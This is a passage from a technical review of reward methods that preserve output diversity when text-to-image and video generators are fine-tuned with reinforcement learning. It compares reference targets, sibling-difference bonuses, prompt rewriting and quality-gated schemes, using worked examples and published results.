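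| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, guidance 3.0 | 40.35 | 82.10 | 23.00 |
| Tuned on MMD, guidance 3.0 | 49.31 | 81.26 | 22.08 |
| Tuned on mutual information, guidance 3.0 | 46.31 | 81.74 | 22.31 |
| Tuned on recall, guidance 3.0 | 45.23 | 82.01 | 22.49 |
| Untuned, guidance 2.0 | 45.95 | 79.20 | 21.19 |

The last row matters because turning the guidance down increases variety without fine-tuning. The model tuned on MMD at guidance 3.0 has higher recall and precision than the untuned model at guidance 2.0, so fine-tuning produced an improvement that lowering the guidance alone did not. The untuned model at 2.0 still has the better FID.

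For faces, the team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the prompt "a headshot of a person", with six pictures per set, and then classified 200 of the tuned model's pictures. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting shares and an even split:

| Attribute | Untuned | Tuned on MMD | Tuned on mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.343 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
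| Glasses or none | 0.375 | 0.0006 | 0.00015 |

A divergence of 0.343 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, 0.578 to about 98 to 2, and 0.001 to about 52 to 48. On these figures, the rewards turned a heavy skew into near-perfect balance, a far larger effect than the one on skin tone at Pinterest. The task was also much easier, with one prompt and two categories instead of a huge range of prompts and four categories.

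Even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average divergence of about 0.0025 in samples of 200, so the smallest values deserve little weight and the table doesn't show which reward is better. CLIP, a network that relates images to text, supplied both the embeddings for the reward and the labels for the test, so its mistakes could affect both in the same way. The references balanced one attribute at a time, and it is unknown whether a model tuned for glasses also became balanced in age.

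MMD rewards resemblance to the reference pictures in every respect that the vision network detects, including some the developer may not have intended. If most of the 25 people with glasses happened to be older men, MMD would reward the generator for making its glasses-wearers older men. A skin-tone classifier has the opposite weakness, since it ignores everything except skin tone.

Neither the generated set nor the reference set needs to be large. In tests on ImageNet, five generated pictures per set gave better results than two or three, and more than five brought no further gain. Five references were too few, but 30 were enough. A score based on five pictures is noisy, but the team's MMD estimate is correct on average because it leaves out self-comparisons, and much of the noise cancels out over many sets.

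### Later versions

Researchers have since developed both kinds of target. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, replaced the shared parity score with a reward for each picture that depends on how common its category is in the group. If $N_k$ of the $N$ pictures belong to category $k$, and the target share of that category is $t_k$, the general form of the reward is

$$r_k = \log \frac{N t_k}{N_k}$$

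If the target is half men and half women, a group of 20 pictures with 15 women and 5 men gives each picture of a man a reward of $\log(10/5) = 0.69$ and each picture of a woman a reward of $\log(10/15) = -0.41$. The experiments used a slightly different formula for uniform targets. *HoloFair* trained on gender, age and race together and scored the results with an index from 0 to 1, which combines results on neutral prompts and on prompts that describe a person as, for example, "successful" or "aggressive". The index rose from 0.521 to 0.677 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

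The improvement was uneven. On a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same gender and 1 means an equal split, pictures of "intelligent" people rose from 0.17 to 0.44, but pictures of "successful" people fell from 0.40 to 0.31. The reward also treats each attribute separately. If half the pictures show white men and the other half show Asian women, gender and race are both balanced, but there are no white women or Asian men.

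Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward coverage instead of proportions. A scorer grades every picture on each of $D$ target categories, and the set earns the best grade in each category, added up. If category $d$ has probability $q_d$ and membership is all or nothing, the expected score of a set of $k$ pictures is

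$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

Each term is the probability that a category appears at least once in a set. With two or more pictures per set, equal probabilities give the highest total, so the coverage reward has the same optimum as a uniform target. The reward increases most when rare categories become more likely. In sets of five, a small increase in the probability of a category that makes up 2% of the pictures raises the reward about 36 times as much as the same increase for a category that makes up 60%.

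Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for balance across five categories of perceived race and tested it on 200 occupations. Their balance score is 1 when the categories have equal shares and 0 when all images fall into one category. The score, measured with FairFace, a classifier not used in training, rose from 0.494 to 0.771, while a version of the *HoloFair* reward reached 0.561. PickScore rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793. A version of their method that scored each image separately reached a balance score of only 0.521, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a per-image reward does not encourage varied output.

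These balance scores pool the pictures from all 200 occupations, and variety within each occupation improved much less. A batch of 16 pictures of one occupation contained 3.32 of the five categories on average before training and 3.70 afterwards. If every occupation had the same mix as the pool, the average after training would have been about 4.6. Individual occupations must therefore still over-represent particular groups, and some of the balance in the pool comes from those groups differing between occupations.

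Later rewards based on the reference-set reward use much larger sets, because FID compares the mean and spread of the features in two collections, and a handful of pictures is too few to estimate either well. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) solves this by swapping a few new pictures into a large stored set from the same generator. The reward is the negative of the updated set's FID, and the training program regenerates the stored set from time to time. In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026), a picture gets a higher reward if removing it would worsen FID. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses calculus to estimate how a slightly greater share of a given picture would change FID, so the same picture can get different rewards as the overall output changes.

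These methods ease the problem of small groups, but they move away from a chosen target. Their target is a whole collection of real images, including any skews. If 90% of the dentists in the collection have light skin, a generator that shows equal shares of each skin tone will tend to lose reward.

### Who chooses the target

The main objection to all these rewards is that somebody has to supply the target, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, give the example of a language model that, when asked about doctors, returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A uniform target over the same four groups would have more than four times as many Black doctors. Matching the language model's distribution would reproduce an existing inequality that the uniform target would hide, and no calculation can settle which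 is better for a given picture.

Nizam and Davis accept that people will disagree about the target, but argue that declaring it at least makes the disagreement explicit. Their system rewrites prompts and doesn't use fine-tuning. The user picks a target, such as equal shares or published statistics, and the system records it with any sources and the language model's stated confidence. Anyone can then compare the output with the target and object to either one. A generic diversity bonus also favours some mix of people, but that mix is unstated and depends on the geometry of an embedding.

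Onoda and colleagues report a failure that supports this reply. They trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, to balance gender on neutral prompts about "a person", for which the untuned model drew women 91% of the time. On prompts about occupations, the model drew men 65% of the time both before and after training. It had apparently learned to add men to one kind of prompt rather than to balance gender. Because the stated aim was equal shares, simply counting the men and women exposed the problem. Training on other occupations instead of neutral prompts raised the balance score from 0.705 to 0.795.

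However, an audit can be no more reliable than the classifier it uses. In a test on labelled photographs, the scorer that supplied Onoda and colleagues' race reward classified 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. The team therefore drew no conclusions about either group from that scorer alone.

The reply also doesn't address dimensions that nobody listed. Sixteen pictures of dentists, four for each skin tone, earn the maximum parity reward even if they all have the same pose, expression and background. A developer could add targets for those too, but a general-purpose generator has to handle prompts about anything, and a list made for dentists doesn't help with elephants or teapots. Onoda and colleagues tried one target that suits any prompt, a set of seven colour ranges, and their coverage score for it rose from 0.236 to 0.370. Seven differently coloured pictures of the same elephant in the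 same pose would fully satisfy that target.

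## The case for paying each image to differ from its siblings

A bonus that compares each image only with its siblings needs no list of categories and no example pictures, so it can be used with any prompt. Nobody has to decide in advance which features should vary, such as viewpoint for elephants or shape for teapots.

Such a bonus also gives rare views time to improve. Side views may score low early on only because the pretrained model draws them badly. More training could fix this, but under a per-image reward the model may stop producing them first. A bonus that grows as a view becomes rarer keeps that view in the samples, so the ordinary reward can continue training the model to draw it well.

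### A bonus for small clusters

The "creativity bonus" that Liu and colleagues propose in *DiverseGRPO* works this way. It is the cluster-size score $E_i = \sqrt{N/n_k}$, and the training reward is

$$R_i = Q_i + 0.7\,E_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the per-image quality score. GRPO then computes its advantages from these totals.

Take a group of 16 elephants with ten front views, five three-quarter views and one side view. Suppose the quality scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, the same for every image in a cluster. (PickScore averages about 0.88 in the paper's own tests.)

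| View | Images | Quality | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 10 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.79 | +0.51 | −0.50 |
| Three-quarter | 5 | 0.88 | 1.79 | 2.13 | −0.31 | +0.28 |
| Side | 1 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.60 | −3.59 | +3.61 |

The bonus changes training from strongly discouraging the side view to encouraging it about as strongly. The effect shrinks as the clusters become more equal in size. In a group with four clusters of four, every image gets a bonus of 2, so the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and only the quality scores affect training.

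All images in one cluster get the same bonus, so a good side view still has a higher advantage than a poor one. A rare view can therefore improve while the bonus protects it. In a lopsided group like the one in the example, however, the bonus raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.024 to 0.44. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a given difference in quality has only about one eighteenth of its usual effect.

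Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with pictures of an elephant from successive stages of training. At step 720 the model produced a side view, which was rare by then. The clustering identified it, the bonus raised its reward, and the model kept producing side views later in training, with better image quality. A model trained without the method also produced a rare view occasionally, but its images did not stay varied.

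This example covers one prompt, and the paper doesn't report how often side views appeared before and after. The run also used a constraint that holds the first denoising steps close to the pretrained model, so either the constraint or the bonus could have preserved the side view. An ablation, in which the researchers switched the parts on separately, is more informative. The constraint alone preserved some variety, and adding the bonus preserved considerably more at similar quality. Larger bonus weights increased diversity further, although a weight of 5 gained little over a weight of 3 late in training. With both measures, diversity still declined during training, but more slowly than without them.

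A simpler experiment shows the principle without these complications. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the embedding of output $i$, and $h$ sets the size of its neighbourhood. The sum includes the output itself, so $\rho_i$ is 1 for an isolated output and close to 10 for one of ten near-copies. If the elephant clusters were tight and far apart, the rewards of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 would become 0.09, 0.18 and 0.80.

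The test task uses a point moving in a square instead of images. The point starts in a corner, moves up and to the right in short steps, and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The reward has four equally high peaks. GRPO ended with all its probability on one peak, while the version with density scaling put between 24% and 26% on each. Both used the same network and the same underlying reward, so the scaling caused the difference.

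GRPO earned a higher average reward, 6.96 against 4.59, because it stopped close to the top of its peak. The scaled version spread its stopping points roughly in proportion to the reward, as intended. The task is also easier than image generation because distance on a square is the distance that matters, whereas distance between image embeddings may reflect irrelevant features.

### Average distance, with an advantage of its own

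Clustering requires a choice of kernel width and of how many clusters to look for. DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues describe in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, avoids both choices. It gives each image its average squared distance from its siblings:

$$d(x_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x_i) - \mathcal{E}(x_j) \rVert^2$$

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ is DreamSim, as in *DiverseGRPO*. Liu and colleagues considered using the generator's own compressed representation instead, but judged that it may miss differences that people notice. They present the bonus as reward shaping and offer a theorem that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

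Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, arrive at the same bonus from the opposite direction. They begin with a penalty on the average similarity of a model's images and ask how much the penalty changes when one image $x$ becomes slightly more likely. If $z(x)$ is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1, the resulting reward is

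$$r(x) = -\,z(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[z(x')]$$

An image gets a higher reward when it points away from the average image. For embeddings of length 1, DRIFT's distance equals $2 + 2r(x)$, with the average taken over the siblings. DRIFT therefore raises the mean pairwise distance of the model's output and, like that measure, favors extremes over an even spread. Passaro and colleagues point out that the cluster bonus, by contrast, isn't derived from an explicit objective for the output as a whole.

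DRIFT processes the distance in two further steps before using it. It first clips the distance, replacing any value above an upper bound with that bound. A noisy or broken image can lie far from all its siblings, and without the bound its bonus could steer training towards more images like it.

The second step is to normalise the bonus separately. *DiverseGRPO* adds its bonus to the quality score and then computes one advantage from the sum. DRIFT computes an advantage for each part and adds the advantages:

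$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda A_i^{\text{div}}$$

Liu and colleagues normalise the two rewards separately because their scales differ, and the scale of the quality score varies between scorers and over the course of training. Suppose the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 early in training and 0.01 later, while the spread of the bonus stays the same. In a simple sum, the bonus would become five times as influential relative to quality, even with its weight unchanged. With separate normalisation, each advantage has a standard deviation of 1 within the group, so their relative weight stays at $\lambda$.

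The elephants show how much this matters. Let the squared distance be 0.2 between images in the same cluster and 1.0 between images in different clusters, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5:

| View | Average squared distance | Diversity advantage | Quality advantage | Sum with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.52 | −0.73 | +0.51 | +0.15 |
| Three-quarter | 0.79 | +0.99 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| Side | 1.00 | +2.38 | −3.59 | −2.40 |

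DRIFT reduces the pressure against the side view by about a third but doesn't reverse it. The outcome depends on how noisy the quality scores are. If they also varied within each cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the side view's quality advantage would average about −0.85 and its total would be positive. In either case the quality signal keeps its full strength, a clear improvement over the single sum, but a rare view whose images consistently score worse is less protected.

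Separate normalisation gives tiny differences full weight in the bonus, as it does in quality scores. In a group that has almost collapsed, a slight change of shade could receive as large an advantage as a new pose would in a varied group. Passaro and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the group mean from the bonus without dividing by its spread. Their bonus shrinks along with the differences, so it also encourages diversity least when the images are most alike.

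Liu and colleagues varied both settings in an ablation. With a very large $\lambda$, the quality reward rose more slowly, and with a very small one the model lost most of its variety. They settled on $\lambda = 0.5$ with groups of 8 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and $\lambda = 0.6$ with groups of 24 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

The clipping bound affected the stability of training more than its final result. When the bound was too low, the bonuses reached it early in training and diversity fell quickly. Images from the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 have an average squared distance of about 0.75, so a bound of 0.5 would give nearly every image the same bonus. Later in training, normalisation amplified the remaining variation, which added noise and slowed the rise of the quality reward. A bound of 1 gave steadier training than a bound of 2. For embeddings of length 1, an image reaches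 a bound of 2 only if its average similarity to its siblings is zero or less, so that bound would hardly ever take effect.

DRIFT also includes two measures that don't involve the reward. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half of them, and it adds noise to the prompt embedding. The bonus contributes the most of the three. In runs matched by reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward, the bonus alone increased DreamSim diversity by 50%, compared with 24% for image selection and 9% for noise. The bonus optimises DreamSim diversity, however, and its gain in Vendi score was smaller, at 22%. The training prompts for this model were the names of 45 common animals, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one bonus suits every kind of prompt.

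Passaro and colleagues give broader evidence that preserving variety does not require a reference set. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, placing the right objects in a scene and rendering text legibly. One of their bonuses only pushes siblings apart. The other two, based on MMD and on the Fréchet distance (FD, the distance used in FID), also pull the images towards those of the pretrained model. The table compares diversity at the first checkpoint where each model reached a task score of 0.96, measured with an encoder that none of the bonuses used in training.

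| Bonus | Diversity, object task | Diversity, text task |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings only | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| MMD to pretrained images | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| FD to pretrained images | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Untuned model, for comparison | 0.302 | 0.258 |

The bonus without a reference preserved the most variety on both tasks, although its images moved further from those of the pretrained model. All three runs also used KL-style regularization, which was somewhat stronger for the sibling bonus on the text task, so the bonus alone doesn't account for these figures. On the object task, none of the three came close to the untuned model's variety. The extra computation took only 3% to 9% of the time for each training step.

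### Moving the variety into the prompt

Giving the generator different prompts is another way to get different images. Kazimi and colleagues do this for video, using a language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to rewrite the prompts. They give three reasons for leaving the generator unchanged. Training is faster because it doesn't require backpropagating through video sampling, words are a natural way to control camera movement and scene layout, and the rewritten prompts work with any generator, including closed commercial ones.

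DPP-GRPO uses a reference set during training. GPT-5-nano wrote about 3,000 base prompts and ten variants of each, and only variants whose videos scored well on both diversity and fidelity to the request were kept. On its own, the log-determinant reward would favour prompts unrelated to the user's request, so a second term, weighted equally, multiplies the new prompt's similarity to the request by its average similarity to the reference prompts.

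Once trained, the model no longer needs a curated set. It generates one prompt, uses that prompt and the request as input to generate a second that differs from the first, and continues until the set is complete. The curated examples teach the model to vary prompts in general, so the method also applies to requests that the training data didn't cover.

Kazimi and colleagues tested the system on 200 prompts, with 20 videos for each. In the table, TCE measures variety of meaning, and TIE measures variety of visual attributes such as texture and lighting. CLIP measures how well the videos match their prompts. All results are for the video generator Wan2.1.

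| Source of the prompts | TCE | TIE | Vendi score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, repeated | 19.76 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 0.28 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 16.71 | 29.27 | 8.15 | 0.305 |
| Language model after imitation only | 14.05 | 17.13 | 11.05 | 0.251 |
| Trained on relevance only | 20.06 | 35.66 | 8.87 | 0.283 |
| Trained on the log-determinant only | 27.05 | 45.21 | 11.72 | 0.255 |
| Trained on both | 31.95 | 49.09 | 11.29 | 0.311 |

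The full system produced more varied videos than the original prompts did on all three diversity measures, and the videos matched the requests better. GPT-5's rewrites made the videos less varied than repeating the original prompt did, so rewriting alone does not guarantee variety. In a study with ten prompts and four clips per set, participants rated the diversity of the full system's sets at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for Wan2.1 alone. A second generator, CogVideoX, showed similar gains.

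The diversity reward's share of this improvement depends on the measure. Before reinforcement learning began, the language model spent 50 steps imitating the curated variants. By the Vendi score, this imitation accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement. By TCE and TIE, imitation made the videos much less varied, and reinforcement learning produced the whole gain.

DPP-GRPO also computes its reward during reinforcement learning from the embeddings of prompts, not from the videos the user sees. Two prompts with different wording earn a diversity reward even if the generator turns them into the same clip. Other systems avoid this problem by rendering the prompts during training. Shekhawat and colleagues applied their density scaling to a prompt-writing language model and measured crowding among the resulting images. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) also scores the images,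 and it lets the user state in plain words what should vary, such as "dog breeds" or "artistic style".

*T-DIG* is the best evidence of what prompt-level variety can achieve. Its reward is the Vendi score of a set of four images, computed with embeddings that are sensitive to the aspect the user named. Across four open generators, T-DIG increased variety in that aspect to an average of 2.3 times that of ordinary sampling, while fidelity to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The gain was largest for Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein], which give nearly identical images from different seeds.

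The approach also transfers to generators whose weights are private. A bonus that changes the generator's own weights can help users of a closed model only if the model's owner adopts it. Khanuja and colleagues used a language model trained with Qwen-Image, without further training, to write prompts for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Variety in the requested aspect rose by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 when GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts. The rewriting takes about half a second for four prompts.

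Prompt-writing models, however, exploit a diversity reward in their own ways. When Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model on diversity alone, the diversity score almost doubled, from 0.333 to 0.617, but the images stopped following the request, and a fidelity score fell from 0.865 to 0.228. A penalty for poor fidelity fixed that, but the prompts grew to 123 words on average and changed things that the user hadn't asked to vary. A length penalty cut the average to 34 words. The model then began writing prompts that put the original prompt inside the image as a caption, which raised the fidelity score but made the pictures worse. Adding a fourth reward term, based on human preferences, stopped this. The final system had a diversity score of 0.454, still well above the initial 0.333.

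Rewriting prompts also leaves the generator as repetitive as before. A user who likes one of the four rewritten prompts and asks for more images of it will get near-copies, because the variety comes from the differences between the prompts. And no rewrite can produce a view that the generator cannot draw. Kazimi and colleagues found that their videos inherited the generator's difficulty with complex actions such as peeling.

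Viewpoint can be particularly hard to vary through prompts. Kazimi and colleagues chose to work with prompts partly because words can control the camera, and their videos include aerial shots, pans and close-ups. Khanuja and colleagues found that their system could not reliably vary camera angle and framing in still images, and they suggest tuning the generator together with the language model. Video models may learn more from captions that describe camera work, which could explain the difference. If a still-image model draws every elephant from the front, adding "seen from the side" to the prompt may not be enough, whereas a bonus on the images themselves acts directly on the generator, where the variety has collapsed.

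## The case for counting variety only among good images

A bonus for being different rewards a smeared, half-formed picture of an elephant because it looks unlike the other images in its group. This reward can be large under the cluster bonus that Liu and colleagues use in *DiverseGRPO*. In the earlier group of 16 elephant images, the only side view had a quality score of 0.80 and a bonus of 4.00, which adds 2.80 to its reward at the weight of 0.7. If a smeared image with a quality score of 0.50 replaced the side view, it would get the same bonus and a total reward of 3.30, compared with 1.79 for a good front view. Training would then make smeared images more common.

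Liu and colleagues cap distances in DRIFT, which limits the damage, but bad images still receive the capped bonus. Reducing the bonus's weight doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the bonus for good rare views by the same proportion.

*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa et al., 2026) states the objection in general form. Suppose a system scores a set of images by adding their total reward, weighted by $\lambda$, to a diversity score, weighted by $\mu$. One extra unit of diversity then makes up for a loss of $\mu/\lambda$ in total reward, even if the whole loss falls on one image. A set with one terrible image can therefore score higher than a set of four good ones.

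The proposed remedy is to make the bonus conditional: an image has to be good before its difference from the others counts.

### Scaling the advantages of good images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the condition to the advantage. It measures each image's cosine distance $d_i$ to its nearest sibling, using embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and computes

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

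He and colleagues multiply rather than add to avoid balancing two quantities with different scales. They leave negative advantages unchanged so that a poor image gains nothing from being unusual.

The table uses an example group of four images: two similar front views, a side view and a smear. It compares GARDO with a simple additive bonus, which adds the distance to the quality score before GRPO computes the advantages.

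| Image | Quality | Distance to nearest sibling | Plain advantage | Advantage with additive bonus | Advantage with GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.58 | −0.94 | +0.03 |
| Second front view | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.58 | −0.94 | +0.03 |
| Side view | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +0.17 |
| Smear | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.73 | +0.47 | −1.73 |

The additive bonus encourages the smear and discourages both good front views. GARDO discourages the smear at full strength and encourages the side view six times as strongly as either front view.

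All three positive advantages are much smaller than before, however. He and colleagues describe their method as amplifying the advantages of varied, high-quality images, but multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks them. For the untuned model, they measured a mean distance of about 0.22 between images of one prompt, and the nearest sibling is closer than the average one. The 24 images in a GARDO training group also start from the same noise, which probably makes them more alike. Neither the pseudocode nor the list of training settings includes a step that scales the distances back up. If He and colleagues trained with the formula as written, a typical positive advantage shrank to less than a quarter of its size, while negative advantages did not change.

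This matters because shrinking the positive advantages slows collapse even when variety isn't measured. In the earlier two-view model, front views score slightly higher than side views and make up a share $w$ of the output. If all the front views are copies of one another, GARDO reduces their advantages to zero. The side views keep their negative advantages, so they still disappear, but under the replicator equation they do so at $w$ times the speed of plain GRPO. That is half the speed when the two views are equally common and 90% of it when front views make up 90% of the output, so the protection weakens as the collapse proceeds.

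Suppose training multiplied every positive advantage by 0.2, whether or not the image had a near-copy. With equal shares, the side views would disappear at 60% of the original speed. Most of the slowdown in this example therefore comes from shrinking the positive advantages, not from accounting for similarity. He and colleagues compare training with and without their diversity term, which changes both at once. A run with a constant factor would separate the two effects.

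GARDO does more to increase variety when the views are about equally good, because some images of every view then score above average. A good side view that resembles no other image in its group gets a larger advantage than a good front view that resembles many, so side views can become more common.

The demonstration by He and colleagues falls into this favourable category. They trained a small diffusion model to generate points from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, several of which had a high reward. The pretrained model gave the central high-reward cluster only a tenth of the probability density of the others. Ordinary policy-gradient training failed to raise the reward with a strong KL penalty and collapsed with a weak one. With the diversity weighting alone, the model covered all the high-reward clusters, including the central one. The full method, which also applies a KL penalty to selected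 images, did the same and reached the maximum reward.

The experiment shows that a rare mode can recover if it scores well. It doesn't test a rare mode that scores a little worse than the common ones, as the side views above do.

Recovery also depends on the rare mode appearing in the samples, because no bonus or gate can reward an image that isn't in the group. A group of 24 images has a 38% chance of containing an example of a mode that makes up 2% of the output, but only a 2.4% chance if the mode makes up 0.1%.

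*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes how the training images are made. For three quarters of the images, the pretrained model runs roughly the first tenth of the denoising steps and the current model runs the rest. The early steps largely determine the layout, so views that the current model has stopped producing can reappear. Images made entirely by the pretrained model would be less useful, because their scores fall behind as training proceeds and most then get negative advantages. In one set of runs, on a test of object counts and positions, the mixed method increased diversity by 71% while the task score rose from 0.822 to 0.837.

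### Exploring first and filtering afterwards

A gate can also use a fixed threshold instead of the group average. *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies one to the more specialised task of generating new pictures of a particular subject, such as a pet dog, from a photograph the user supplies. Models that keep the dog recognisable often also copy its pose from the photograph.

*DivRL* scores these two things separately. An identity score $I$ measures how much of the subject still matches the photograph in its visual details. A structural score $S$ measures how far the arrangement of parts differs from the photograph's. Both scores depend only on the image and the photograph, so ten pictures of the dog in the same new pose could all score well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about gates than about variety within a set.

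Training has two stages of 3,200 steps each. In the first, the structural score is the only reward, and the model is free to try new poses and viewpoints. It also starts to lose the subject, because a picture of some other dog can differ from the photograph even more. The second stage adds a penalty for images whose identity score is below 0.5:

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } I \geq 0.5 \\ S - 5\,(0.5 - I)^2 & \text{if } I < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

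Above the threshold, a closer match adds no reward, so the model has no incentive to copy the pose. Below it, the penalty starts small, at 0.05 for an identity score of 0.4, and rises to 0.45 for a score of 0.2. A picture slightly below the threshold can still offset the penalty with a more unusual structure, so the condition is softer than the word "gate" suggests.

The table shows results for Flux-Kontext, the image-editing model that Wang and colleagues tuned. The last two columns report measures they did not use as rewards.

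| Training reward | Identity | Structural difference | Structural difference, other network | Overlap of outlines (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.433 | 0.694 |
| Identity only | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.383 | 0.757 |
| Structure only | 0.562 | 0.704 | 0.489 | 0.634 |
| Both, with the gate | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.453 | 0.694 |

The gated model kept two thirds of the structural gain and had a slightly higher identity score than the untuned model. With features from another network, it kept only about a third of the gain, and the outlines overlapped with the photograph's as much as before training. A human-preference score fell from 0.294 to 0.287. The method seems to work, but its effect is small.

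Wang and colleagues also trained models on weighted sums of the two scores. No weighting increased both the share of images that kept the subject's identity and the structural variety of those images. They conclude that the two rewards conflict when summed and that the gate removes this conflict.

Wang and colleagues' own tests of the gate's settings weaken this conclusion. They tried six combinations of threshold and penalty weight, and only the one in the table beat the untuned model on both identity and structure, so a gate apparently needs careful tuning too. Stricter thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 should have protected identity better, but they gave identity scores of 0.596 and 0.570. A penalty ten times as heavy gave 0.580, which they attribute to unstable training. These irregular results suggest that chance differences between runs could be as large as the improvement from 0.605 to 0.614.

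### A floor for every image in the set

Zhai and colleagues turn the condition into a requirement on the whole set. Every image must reach a reward floor $\rho$, and the set must reach a diversity level $\delta$. The sets they aim for have the distribution

$$\pi^*(x^1, \dots, x^K) \propto \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(x^k)\, \mathbf{1}[r(x^k) \geq \rho]\right) \mathbf{1}[D(x^1, \dots, x^K) \geq \delta]$$

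where $p_\theta$ is the generator's own distribution and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. Once an image clears the floor, a higher score brings no further benefit, so high scores elsewhere in the set cannot compensate for a bad image.

Their system, SatisDive, works during image generation and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The simplest way to meet the requirements would be to generate sets until one qualifies, but this is slow. If each image independently has a 50% chance of clearing the floor, all four images in a set will clear it only one time in 16.

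SatisDive instead adjusts the partly denoised images. It sets a cutoff a fixed amount below the best score in the set and gives each image a weight $q$ that rises from near 0 below the cutoff to near 1 above it. It measures the set's diversity as the average distance over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two $q$ values.

A pair of images counts only to the extent that both are good. Suppose that in the group of two front views, a side view and a smear, each front view is 0.30 from the side view and the smear is 0.60 from every other image. The ordinary mean distance is 0.41, and the smear accounts for most of it. Giving the smear a weight of 0 and the other images a weight of 1 lowers the mean to 0.22.

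If an image still scores poorly late in the process, SatisDive replaces it with a copy of a better one. Random noise in the remaining steps and the pressure for diversity then make the two images diverge.

Zhai and colleagues tested sets of four images from FLUX.1-dev on 499 prompts. They set the reward floor at the untuned model's median, 9.66. They compared SatisDive with NegToMe, which pushes images apart without using their scores, and with FK steering and DAS, which use only the scores.

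| Method | Average score of the worst image | Images above the floor | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.60 | 50% | 0.663 |
| NegToMe | 6.30 | 28% | 0.885 |
| FK steering | 9.54 | 57% | 0.306 |
| DAS | 10.06 | 61% | 0.059 |
| SatisDive | 9.39 | 55% | 0.555 |

NegToMe shows the danger of increasing variety without regard to quality. It produced the most varied sets and by far the worst images. In one example with another generator, SANA, NegToMe's lowest-scoring picture of a car was almost completely black. SatisDive lost some diversity compared with ordinary sampling, but far less than the reward-only methods did.

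"Floor" is too strong a name, since 45% of SatisDive's images were still below it. The results on SANA were better. At one setting, 74% of the images met the floor, compared with 50% for ordinary sampling, but diversity fell from 0.706 to 0.591.

An ablation suggests that the diversity term contributes little to diversity, which fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 on FLUX.1-dev when the term was removed. When weak images were not replaced, the results were close to those of ordinary sampling. Replacement raises the worst score by swapping a weak image for a variant of a good one, and the resulting pairs had a DreamSim distance of only 0.195. Capping the reward is not enough either. When Zhai and colleagues modified DAS on SANA so that scores above the floor no longer counted, its diversity rose only from 0.016 to 0.066.

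### Unusual images that score below the bar

In GARDO, an image has to score above its group's average to earn a diversity bonus, and this average rises as the model improves. Unless all the scores are equal, some images always fall below it, even if every image is excellent. For example, if a group has 23 front views that score 1.0 and one side view that scores 0.9, the side view's advantage is −4.8, and GARDO leaves it there however different the side view is from the rest. An additive bonus might have offset this negative advantage. GARDO's rule prevents a smeared image from being rewarded for being unusual, but it also withholds any reward from a good image that shows a less popular view.

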